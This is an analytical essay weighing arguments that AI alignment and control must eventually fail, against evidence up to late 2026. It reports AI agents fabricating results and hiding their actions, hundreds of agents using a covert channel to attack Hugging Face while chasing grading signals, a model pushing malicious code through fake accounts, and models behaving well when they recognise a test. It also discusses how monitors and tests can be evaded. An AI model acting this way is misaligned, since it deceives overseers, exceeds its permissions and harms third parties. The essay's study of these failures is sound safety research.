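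Yampolskiy expects a high hazard mainly because defenders can keep up with a smarter system for a while but not indefinitely, since they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness. He adds that, as far as he knows, people have made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree*, he also argues that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it can last.

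These are reasons to expect the hazard to rise as systems improve, but they don't establish a minimum that nobody can lower. Fridman objects that making a model misbehave is a long way from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that the damage grows with the system's abilities. That's a fair answer about how bad a failure could be, but it doesn't address how often one would occur. Hidden code is a serious problem for verifying a whole system, but a permission program can still block an action regardless of which code requests it. Defenders can also use AI systems, though this helps only if those systems are trustworthy.

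Perpetual motion is also a poor comparison. A perpetual motion machine must run without outside energy, as stated in a footnote to *designing for perpetual control*, but AI safety has no such restriction. Developers can draw on new money, staff and knowledge every year.

The essay *Designing for perpetual control* also quotes Yampolskiy's description of a device that would "always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe". People may not need a guarantee, but making each version only as safe as the last is not enough. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, failure within a century is more likely than not. To keep the total risk low, developers have to make later versions safer or release fewer of them. If each new version has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing one a year for a century gives a total risk of about 10%, and releasing one a week gives more than 99%.

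### The first critical try

In a related argument, Yudkowsky says people have to succeed on the "first critical try" at aligning a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yampolskiy similarly contrasts AI with cybersecurity, where the victim of a hack can recover by getting a new password and credit card.

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try with things they can't repair, so a first try won't necessarily fail. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission, and it unfolded successfully where no repair crew could reach it. If those points were independent, each needed to be about 99.97% reliable for the mission to have a 90% chance of success. Engineers could reach that reliability because they had tested the parts on the ground under conditions much like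 those in space.

The argument about AI therefore depends on how closely earlier systems and tests resemble the critical one. Unlike a telescope, an AI system might scheme, and then years of good results would be weak evidence of how it would behave on the first day it could succeed in taking control. When Fridman asked whether gradual improvement might help, Yampolskiy answered that developers haven't made any system safe even at its present level of ability. This is a reason to doubt that developers are ready, but they can still learn from present failures because most are recoverable.

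Success on the first try wouldn't remove the later risk. If the first critical system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk afterwards is 1% a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the total risk is about 26%.

### Recovery and independence

The formula for cumulative failure treats every failure as final. If people can recover from 99 failures in 100, a constant 1% chance of failure each year leads to a 1% chance of an irreversible failure within a century, instead of 63%. Backups, spare equipment and the ability to switch a system off raise the chance of recovery. They don't help if an AI system gains enough power to prevent repairs, so the share of failures that people can recover from may shrink as systems become more capable.

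The harm from a failure also depends on whether other systems fail at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, but when any fail, usually only one or two do, and the others may be able to contain the damage. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, but a failure would leave no working copy. Copies with the same weights are probably closer to the second case.

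Safeguards raise the same issue. Liu recommends several layers of protection, so that a failure gets through only if every layer misses it. If three safeguards each catch 90% of failures and their misses are independent, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. If all three are language models with the same blind spot, one in ten may get through.

Even the risks in different years may be linked, because people don't know the true hazard rate. Suppose a system is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a hazard of 2% a year. The average hazard is 1%, but the chance of failure within a century is 43%, compared with 63% if the hazard were known to be 1% a year, and it never exceeds 50% however long the system runs. Each year without a failure makes it more likely that the system is the safe kind. For catastrophes, this evidence builds up slowly. By the 3/*n* rule, it would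 take about 30,000 years of failure-free operation, summed across independent systems, to show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.01% a year.

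## The argument that machines' physical needs will displace humans

Keeping the risk from AI low for centuries would take corrections that never fall too far behind. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that corrections must eventually fall behind, even if the first AGI is aligned and tries to keep people alive. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, concerns machinery that keeps learning and can make all its own parts without human help. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen counts a fully automated economy as an example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

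1. Such machinery keeps changing as it learns, repairs itself and builds new parts.
2. Its parts have side effects that nobody can fully track, including the machinery itself.
3. Parts whose side effects help them last or multiply become more common.
4. Machines need different physical conditions from living things.
5. No control process can correct enough of these side effects.
6. So the planet gradually becomes uninhabitable for people.

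Suppose an aligned AI runs every factory on Earth, and an update to some cooling plants makes them leak a gas that slows corrosion but damages people's lungs. Machines near those plants last longer, so the updated plants become more common over the years, even though producing the gas was never one of the AI's goals and the AI may not even measure it.

Substrate-needs convergence depends only on which parts of an AI survive, so it doesn't require the AI to plan. Under instrumental convergence, by contrast, an AI seeks power because it has worked out that power would serve its goals. Ellen compares substrate-needs convergence to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats less afraid of cats. The cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat ends up serving the parasite's reproduction, even though the parasite has no goals and the rat is far more intelligent. The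 argument also applies without competing AI systems, since even a single AI consists of many parts that can spread at different rates. If the argument is right, giving an AI the right goals is not enough. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that people can be safe from AGI only by not building it.

### Whether machines and people need different worlds

Ellen illustrates the fourth premise with temperature. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and chips run best cold, but people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. Machines would also do better without the oxygen and water that make metal rust.

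This shows that the needs differ, but not that they conflict. A factory can keep its furnace hot without heating the town next door. Ellen also stresses that hardware tolerates a wider range of conditions than people do, which means it can work in conditions that suit people. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, but expects them to have innumerable other needs that they can't meet locally. That claim is hard to assess without examples.

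The premise is more convincing if it concerns growth instead of chemistry. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of a dialogue by Landry, argues that even machines made of carbon would compete with people for resources, much as people have outcompeted chimpanzees. Waste heat alone would eventually be a problem. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 2.3% a year, in less than 400 years machines would give off heat faster than Earth absorbs it from the Sun, whatever they were made of. But this assumes that nobody stops the growth, so it depends on the fifth premise.

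Yen's summary also argues that life could survive only behind a barrier that stayed perfect forever, because a single pinhole would let self-replicating machines through. Only machines would be strong enough to maintain the barrier. But as in Hendrycks's argument, people would have too little to offer in return, so the machines would have no reason to maintain it.

The pinhole claim assumes that nobody responds to a breach. If the machines guarding the barrier destroyed the first intruders, a small hole wouldn't be fatal. The claim about payment assumes that the machines don't care about people, and a critic of Yen's summary objected that this just restates the ordinary alignment problem. An aligned AI would maintain the barrier without payment. A defender of the argument replied that alignment depends on a shared metabolism, so agents must diverge if they get their energy in different ways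 and converge if they get it in the same way. But soldiers in rival armies share a metabolism and aren't aligned with each other.

### How much a controller has to control

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped edit, states the fifth premise in its strongest form, that the control an AI would need to preserve its goals is "strictly greater" than the control available to any system of any type. The post doesn't prove this claim, and people on both sides of the later discussion agreed that it is the main crux.

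Ellen argues that to control something, an AI has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goals and then act. Each step captures only part of the world, so the AI always misses some effects. But selection acts on every effect that helps a part survive, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Ellen concludes that selection must overcome the AI's control.

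One of the limits Ellen cites is the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. It states that a controller can protect an outcome only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it faces. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room comfortable:

| Disturbance | Heat | Cool | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
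| Snow | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
| Heat wave | Too hot | Comfortable | Too hot |
| Mild rain | Too hot | Too cold | Comfortable |
| Mild wind | Too hot | Too cold | Comfortable |

Every row has to contain a response that keeps the room comfortable. Without a cooler, the thermostat fails in a heat wave, however well it predicts the weather. But three responses are enough for these five kinds of weather, and would be enough for 5,000 if each called for heating, cooling or neither. The blog post *Requisite Variety* defines the variety a controller needs as the smallest number of responses that includes an acceptable one for every disturbance.

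A stricter version of Ashby's law applies when the same response never leads to the same outcome after two different disturbances. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible. For example, a controller with ten responses to 1,000 disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below 100. Whether this limit matters depends on the outcomes, which could be 100 slightly different temperatures between 20 and 21 °C.

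A controller therefore has to match only the variety that affects the outcome it protects. A bedroom contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, and a thermostat keeps it warm without tracking any of them. An AI could likewise miss most of its side effects and still keep the planet habitable. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, agree that no system can counter every possible disturbance, but they don't think control requires this. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

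- whoever is in control can set goals and change them;
- a loop of sensing, deciding and acting works as intended;
- the system has enough variety to deal with its environment;
- the goals of its subsystems fit well enough with its own.

A shepherd with a dog meets this standard without directly controlling each sheep.

Protecting a planet is much harder than heating a room, partly because nobody has a complete list of the conditions people need. A thermostat that measures only temperature won't detect carbon monoxide. Chin and colleagues also warn that a controller with enough variety now may not have enough later. An AI could partly make up for the incomplete list by monitoring people's health, which might reveal a new poison before anyone had identified it.

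Industry has already produced a side effect of the kind Ellen describes. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had intended the damage, and nobody was monitoring for it. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is now recovering. This late correction worked because the damage was slow and reversible.

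*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggests that the world may be more like three orbiting bodies, where tiny prediction errors grow exponentially, than like a gas, where the random movements of molecules average out. But people can control things that they can't predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path shaped by the gravity of the Sun and Earth, and engineers keep it there with small corrections every few weeks. Their predictions don't have to be perfect, as long as they correct errors faster than the errors grow.

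### When people are too slow

Speed is a serious problem if people are supposed to do the correcting. *Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that people could not control a superintelligence. Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that a superintelligence would outmaneuver anyone who tried to control it against its goals, and that competition would keep developers from taking the necessary care. He also argues that control would fail even if the system were perfectly aligned, because it would think too fast and its work would be too complex.

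His analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for the company. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around the executive, because otherwise they could hardly get anything done.

The analogy is a good argument that people couldn't approve a superintelligence's decisions one by one. *Requisite Variety* reaches a similar conclusion about an AGI that reports honestly and asks people whenever it is unsure. If the system has a million questions a day and people can answer 1,000, most go unanswered. People could keep up if the number of important questions stayed the same as the system grew, though according to the post this would take extreme luck. They could also keep up if a limited amount of information about their wishes were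 enough to guide the system from then on.

A permission program can enforce limits that people set in advance, at machine speed, but people would have to rely on the system's own alignment to prevent harms that nobody has defined. Aguirre separates control from alignment, and a system that people can't control may still treat them well. He also accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers used formally verified systems and expanded their abilities gradually, though he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. His argument is a strong warning about the present path, but it doesn't support the premise that no controller of any kind could be good enough. To support that premise, Landry and Ellen have to show that even a superintelligence couldn't control its own parts.

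### Could an AI police its own parts?

Natural selection needs variation, so one objection is that an AI could prevent selection by copying its parts exactly. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, a critic suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen answers that such codes protect stored bits but not the behavior of the whole system, which changes as the system learns and connects its parts in new ways. The further a change is from the level of bits, the harder it is to define what counts as an error.

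This is a good reply to the claim that there would be no variation at all. But an AI can let some things change and not others. For example, it could test any change to an approved design before its factories build the new part. That would slow its growth, and the tests would miss some problems, but harmful variants would spread much less easily.

Ellen argues that a larger AI would be worse at this. It takes several pieces of code to monitor the side effects of one piece, and each of these has side effects of its own. The number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially with the number of parts. But an AI doesn't have to monitor every interaction, any more than an immune system does. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares harmful variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. Whales have many more cells than people but don't appear to have far more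 cancer, which suggests that evolution gave them better defenses and that control doesn't have to weaken as parts multiply.

The outcome depends on whether selection or correction is faster. Suppose a harmful variant spreads 10% faster than the rest in each generation, but inspectors remove 20% of its copies. Its share then shrinks by about 12% per generation. In terms of the Price equation, correction outweighs selection. If inspectors never detect the variant, its ratio to the other variants grows more than 100-fold in 50 generations. Ellen points out that inspection therefore favors variants that inspectors can't detect.

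That is the best reply to this group of objections, but it has a limit. A variant may evade every inspection of its code, but it can't make the planet uninhabitable without changing something people need. An AI that monitors what people need would eventually notice. The remaining danger is that it notices too late, when the damage is irreversible or the variant is too widespread to remove. Ellen is right that any delay between detection and correction gives harmful effects time to spread. But Ellen estimates that new generations of hardware would take days to months to produce. That gives a fast AI a lot of time to react to new hardware, though software can spread much faster.

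Another critic asked why an aligned superintelligence wouldn't foresee this, and imagined a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon and kills himself to protect his neighbors. Similarly, an aligned AI that found that substrate-needs convergence was true could shut itself down while it still cared about people. A defender replied that the AI might have other goals, or might not stay aligned long enough to act. But if other goals matter more to the AI than people's survival, it was not aligned in the sense granted for the sake of argument. If its alignment fails before it can act, the defender has to explain why that must happen so soon.

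Machines could also leave Earth for places that suit them better. Ellen compares counting on this to hoping that an invasive species in Australia will move to another island. Even if most machines left, those that stayed could multiply. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies only on machines leaving, but a civilization able to move its industry into space might also be able to control any that remain.

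The argument also needs a timescale. A critic of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* pointed out that a proof about infinite time would have little practical importance, since everything possible happens eventually. The post's author replied that the argument doesn't assume infinite time. *The Control Problem* cites Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. In support, Ellen argues that machines would evolve faster than living things did because they could repurpose existing software, copy code exactly between standard parts and build new hardware quickly. These are reasons to expect fast evolution, but they don't establish the 500-year figure, which would also depend on how quickly the AI corrected its mistakes.

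### The search for a proof

Uncontainability is Ellen's name for the claim that nobody can guarantee an acceptably low long-run risk of extinction from AGI. Convergence is the stronger claim that the probability of extinction approaches 1.

Landry has worked out his reasoning in his own formal notation rather than standard mathematics. To make it easier to check, Ellen and Landry began working on a mathematical model of uncontainability with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future. Their project description, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledges that nobody had yet constructed a theorem proving uncontainability "from empirically sound premises". The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the work with two grants.

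In June 2025 Horizon Omega hosted a three-day *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville. The announced researchers included Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy, and the reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen sets out a program for the field: establish limits on control, identify processes that exceed them, and derive a contradiction with long-term safety.

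Substrate-needs convergence is therefore a scenario, not a proof. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* tries only to show that it is plausible, and largely succeeds. The first three premises are reasonable, and the fourth can rest on growth instead of chemistry. The argument depends on the fifth, because without it an AI could notice the harmful changes and reverse them. To prove it, Landry and Ellen would have to state which conditions people need and show that no possible controller could remove harmful variants as fast as they spread, not just that every controller misses something.

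## What observations would confirm or refute each argument

Landry and Ellen's premise that no controller could keep up is an empirical claim, so observations could support or weaken it. Each of the other arguments also has at least one empirical premise.

| Argument | Premise that could be false | Would support the argument | Would count against it | Does present evidence bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
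| Undecidability | Useful AI systems can't belong to a class that people can check | Checkable designs always turn out much less capable | A capable system with a proof that it keeps an important, broad rule | Only for narrow rules, such as file permissions |
| Self-modification | A system can't change much and still prove each version safe | Proof requirements block nearly every useful change | A system improves greatly while every version passes a proof check | Hardly, because developers test new models instead of proving them safe |
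| Cost of verification | Nobody can design large networks that are cheap to check | Checking costs soar even for networks designed to be checkable | A verified safety property of a full-sized language model | A little, from very small networks |
| Optimization pressure | Flaws in the proxy outgrow developers' ability to correct them | Reward hacking gets more frequent or more serious in each generation | It declines over several generations, in real use as well as in tests | Yes, but it is mixed |
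| Wrong goals | Training favors unintended goals over intended ones | Models that pass tests pursue other goals when they think nobody is watching | Behavior stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is in a test | Yes, but it is ambiguous |
| Natural selection | Competition outweighs people's choice of which systems spread | Rule-breaking systems gain customers and computing power even after exposure | Exposure reliably costs them both | Only small experiments |
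| Entropy and drift | Correction can't keep up with drift | Systems get worse for years despite regular correction | Errors stay level for years at an affordable cost | Only short experiments |
| Accumulated failures | The yearly chance of an irreversible failure can't fall far enough | Serious incidents become more common as systems spread | They become steadily rarer, even as systems gain power | A little, from incidents people could recover from |
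| Machines' physical needs | No controller can remove harmful variants fast enough | Automated industries cause harms that spread faster than anyone can correct them | Self-sufficient industry runs for decades without such harms | No, because no such industry exists |

### Theorems and deadlines

An experiment can't refute a theorem, but it can refute a premise used to apply the theorem to the world. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180°. A traveler who goes from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole traces a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270°. The journey refutes the assumption that the Earth's surface is flat, but Euclid's proof still holds. Similarly, if a company built a capable AI system and proved that it never deceives its users, Rice's theorem would still be true, but the company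 would have refuted the bridging premise that useful systems can't belong to a class that people can check.

Claims without a timescale are hard to test, even when they concern the world. The claim that alignment will eventually fail is compatible with any number of years without a failure. The claim that researchers will eventually solve alignment has the same weakness. A prediction of at least a 10% chance of catastrophe each year is easier to test. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against it, since a run that long would have at most about a 4% chance if the prediction were correct.

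The phrase "hard enough" makes the argument from optimization pressure similarly difficult to refute. Whenever a proxy works well, a proponent can say the system hasn't optimized it hard enough yet. Gao and colleagues' curves avoid this problem because they predict where the true score will start to fall.

Proponents can make a long-range claim easier to test by naming early signs. If selection among machine parts could destroy the ecosystem within 500 years, inspectors in highly automated industries should start failing to keep up with harmful side effects long before that.

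### Whether reward hacking is getting worse

Developers haven't eliminated reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, speculates that current models try to appear successful on many kinds of tasks, possibly at the expense of other aims. It adds that a similar cause may explain overeagerness, a fault described in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with its models.

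In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. So the problem extends well beyond one company. But we can't tell whether it is growing without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how often earlier models did the same things.

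Reward hacking can also change in kind. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes four levels. A model may exploit surface features (such as length or flattery), fabricate the reasoning behind an answer, exploit the blind spots of the network that grades it, or tamper with the tests, tools or logs. Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to move toward tampering. If they are right, reward hacking could become rarer and still do more damage, so researchers need to track its severity as well as its frequency.

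Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead it to deceive people and hide its intentions, and that these faults can persist through later safety training. This would strengthen the argument from optimization pressure, because a small flaw in the reward could corrupt behavior the reward doesn't measure.

How far the damage spreads seems to depend partly on how developers present the shortcut. In a method called inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to cheat only when told to. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that Tan and colleagues prevented wider misalignment this way, and that Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by using the method during reinforcement learning.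 Anthropic also warns that an effective instruction may be hard to pick in advance, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

Inoculation prompting doesn't correct the flawed reward. When it prevents the wider harm, that harm must have come partly from what the model learned from the reward, which developers can influence. This counts against the view that an imperfect reward inevitably corrupts the whole system.

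### Whether errors become more coherent

If training gives capable systems the wrong goals, we would expect many of their failures to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether failures instead become more erratic. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an incoherence of 0, while one that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has an incoherence of 1. The average squared error is 4 in both cases.

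The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent errors on hard tasks. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, the larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

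*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. Because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. A model that pursued one wrong goal by a different route each time could also score as incoherent if researchers measured only the route. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, even apart from such objections.

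Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what they can learn from it about open-ended or hidden goals. The models they tested also date from the summer of 2025. Their results are therefore only weak evidence against the argument from wrong goals. The researchers don't rule out that a model could coherently pursue a bad goal that developers trained for by mistake, and for that reason they recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking.

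### Whether the sharp left turn has failed to appear

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Snider (2026) reports in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky had named this in advance as a dangerous threshold. Snider agrees that the proof means very powerful AI is near, but argues that the sharp left turn, in which abilities generalize and alignment doesn't, has not happened. Claude became a superhuman mathematician, yet people can leave it unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Snider believes Claude could have falsely claimed that the problem was too hard without Alpöge noticing, but it kept working.

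This is reasonable evidence against the idea that superhuman ability in one field is enough to break alignment. It is weaker evidence against Soares's sharp left turn, in which abilities generalize to many areas at once. Snider writes that superhuman research came before "broad real-world autonomy", so the conditions for Soares's prediction may not exist yet. One successful project is also a small sample, and other Claude models behaved badly in cybersecurity tests the same year.

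In a reply to Snider, the commenter Random Developer suspects that the only kind of alignment that exists will fail the first time a superintelligence is strongly motivated to see it fail. No observation before then could refute this claim. The dispute would be easier to settle if Yudkowsky and Soares named a level of ability and autonomy at which misalignment should already have appeared, and if Snider named a failure at that level that would count as a left turn.

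### Whether rule-breaking spreads among agents

Hendrycks's argument predicts that profitable behavior will spread even if developers have trained against it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with agents whose weights stay fixed but who learn from a record of past actions and rewards added to their next prompt. The agents don't reproduce, but a strategy can spread when they imitate one another.

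In one game, eight copies of the small model Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, and the others kept what they had. Every agent then saw all the choices and results. When four colluders were enough, the untrained model's collusion rate was 76.8%. Training against collusion lowered it to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. The rate then climbed over three rounds if collusion needed only two or four agents. If it needed six or eight, early failures made the agents less likely to collude, and the rate often fell almost to zero.

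The game supports both Hendrycks's claim that profitable behavior spreads and the reply that people can stop it by making it unprofitable. It is less clear that the agents recognized their behavior as wrong. In one recorded game, their reasoning was about whether to share information.

In another experiment, an agent lost 0.7 units when it solved a mathematics problem with a coding tool and 0.2 when it solved one without the tool. Two versions of a smaller Qwen model, trained to use the tool when appropriate, at first used it on 57% and 59% of hard problems. After five rounds of practice on easy problems, they used it on 17% and 29%, and their accuracy on hard problems fell from about 60% to below 50%.

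Han and colleagues call this a drift toward self-interested behavior. But a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth its extra cost whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agents probably drew the wrong lesson from easy problems, which is different from profiting by breaking a rule. Because the weights never changed, developers could presumably undo the drift by deleting the record.

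In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their side, but agents trained to keep to their role rarely did, even in later rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that experience erodes alignment, but these results suggest that training can sometimes prevent this, at least over a few rounds.

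Agents can also behave worse in a team without learning anything between rounds. Großmann's example of organizations that met business goals better but did worse on ethics comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal in a situation where US regulators had accused a real company of misconduct. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The other two tasks asked for software, one a news recommender that could gain views by promoting false stories and the other a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

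With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents refused more of the business tasks than teams did, but this explained only about a fifth of their advantage in ethics. Among proposals that weren't refusals, those from single agents scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

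Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have happened because managers divided the work into narrow parts, and ethical limits that nobody had written into those parts got lost. Agents that raised concerns also lost influence because their colleagues stopped emailing them. This resembles Hendrycks's mechanism on a small scale, since the most willing agents shaped the final proposal even though nobody had chosen them for their willingness.

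However, the gap isn't inevitable. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, both improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, but this is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble working in a team at all.

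### Three events in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the grading worked.

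This is strong evidence that reward hacking persists in very capable systems. It also counts against treating the failures of similar agents as independent, since more than half of those that found the shared channel joined the attack. The failure was not erratic, since hundreds of agents divided up the work and pursued a passing score for days.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had run the test 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents took such action in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to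 a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

In November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its test results, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

Pessimists can point out that these failures involved some of the most capable models of the time, after years of alignment work. Greater ability also made the failures more serious, since a weaker model couldn't have attacked a company. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

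The same events also show people finding and responding to failures. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI stopped the release of a model that fell short in its tests. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

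Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again, which suggests that it would catch many incidents of the same kind. If it had only a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have found all four only one time in 16. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident, since all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to attack anyone.

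Pessimists and optimists can both be right if failures become rarer per task while AI systems take on more tasks. If each new generation of models fails half as often per task but does three times as many tasks, the number of failures grows by half with each generation. The damage per failure could grow too. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that people usually restrict present models and check their work, especially where mistakes would be serious. It predicts that companies will relax these limits because autonomous systems will be more productive. The harmless outcome of AISI's incident is therefore weak evidence about systems with more freedom.

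### Good behavior during tests

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models behaved better. The cause may be better training, or the models may have detected that they were in a test. AISI found that the newer models' outputs more often identified the situation as a test.

The main weakness of evidence from tests is that a model can pass either because it is aligned or because it recognizes the test and hides its faults. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This result is encouraging whether or not the models recognized the test, but more so if they thought the work was real.

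More tests help only if a concealing model sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing something. If a concealing model would recognize every test and behave well, a million good results leave the chance at 10%. But if it has a 1% chance of not recognizing each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize, a thousand good results lower the chance to less than 0.1%.

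Passing the tests after retraining is ambiguous for the same reason. If one retraining in five produces a sound model, sound models always pass, and the tests catch seven out of eight unsound ones, then a third of the models that pass are unsound. GPT-6.2 Astra's release is therefore evidence of progress only to the extent that OpenAI's tests catch models that have merely learned to pass.

Bad behavior can be ambiguous too, because a model may attack a person it thinks is part of a simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was at first unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack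 would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Researchers can distinguish alignment from concealment by changing what a model believes about its situation and nothing else. An aligned model should behave equally well whether or not it thinks it is in a test. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make attacks less frequent, which weakens the explanation that it attacked because it thought the target was simulated. This method is limited because a model may not believe what researchers tell it. Researchers could also find and weaken the signals inside the network that represent being in a test. If the model still behaved well, concealment would be less likely.

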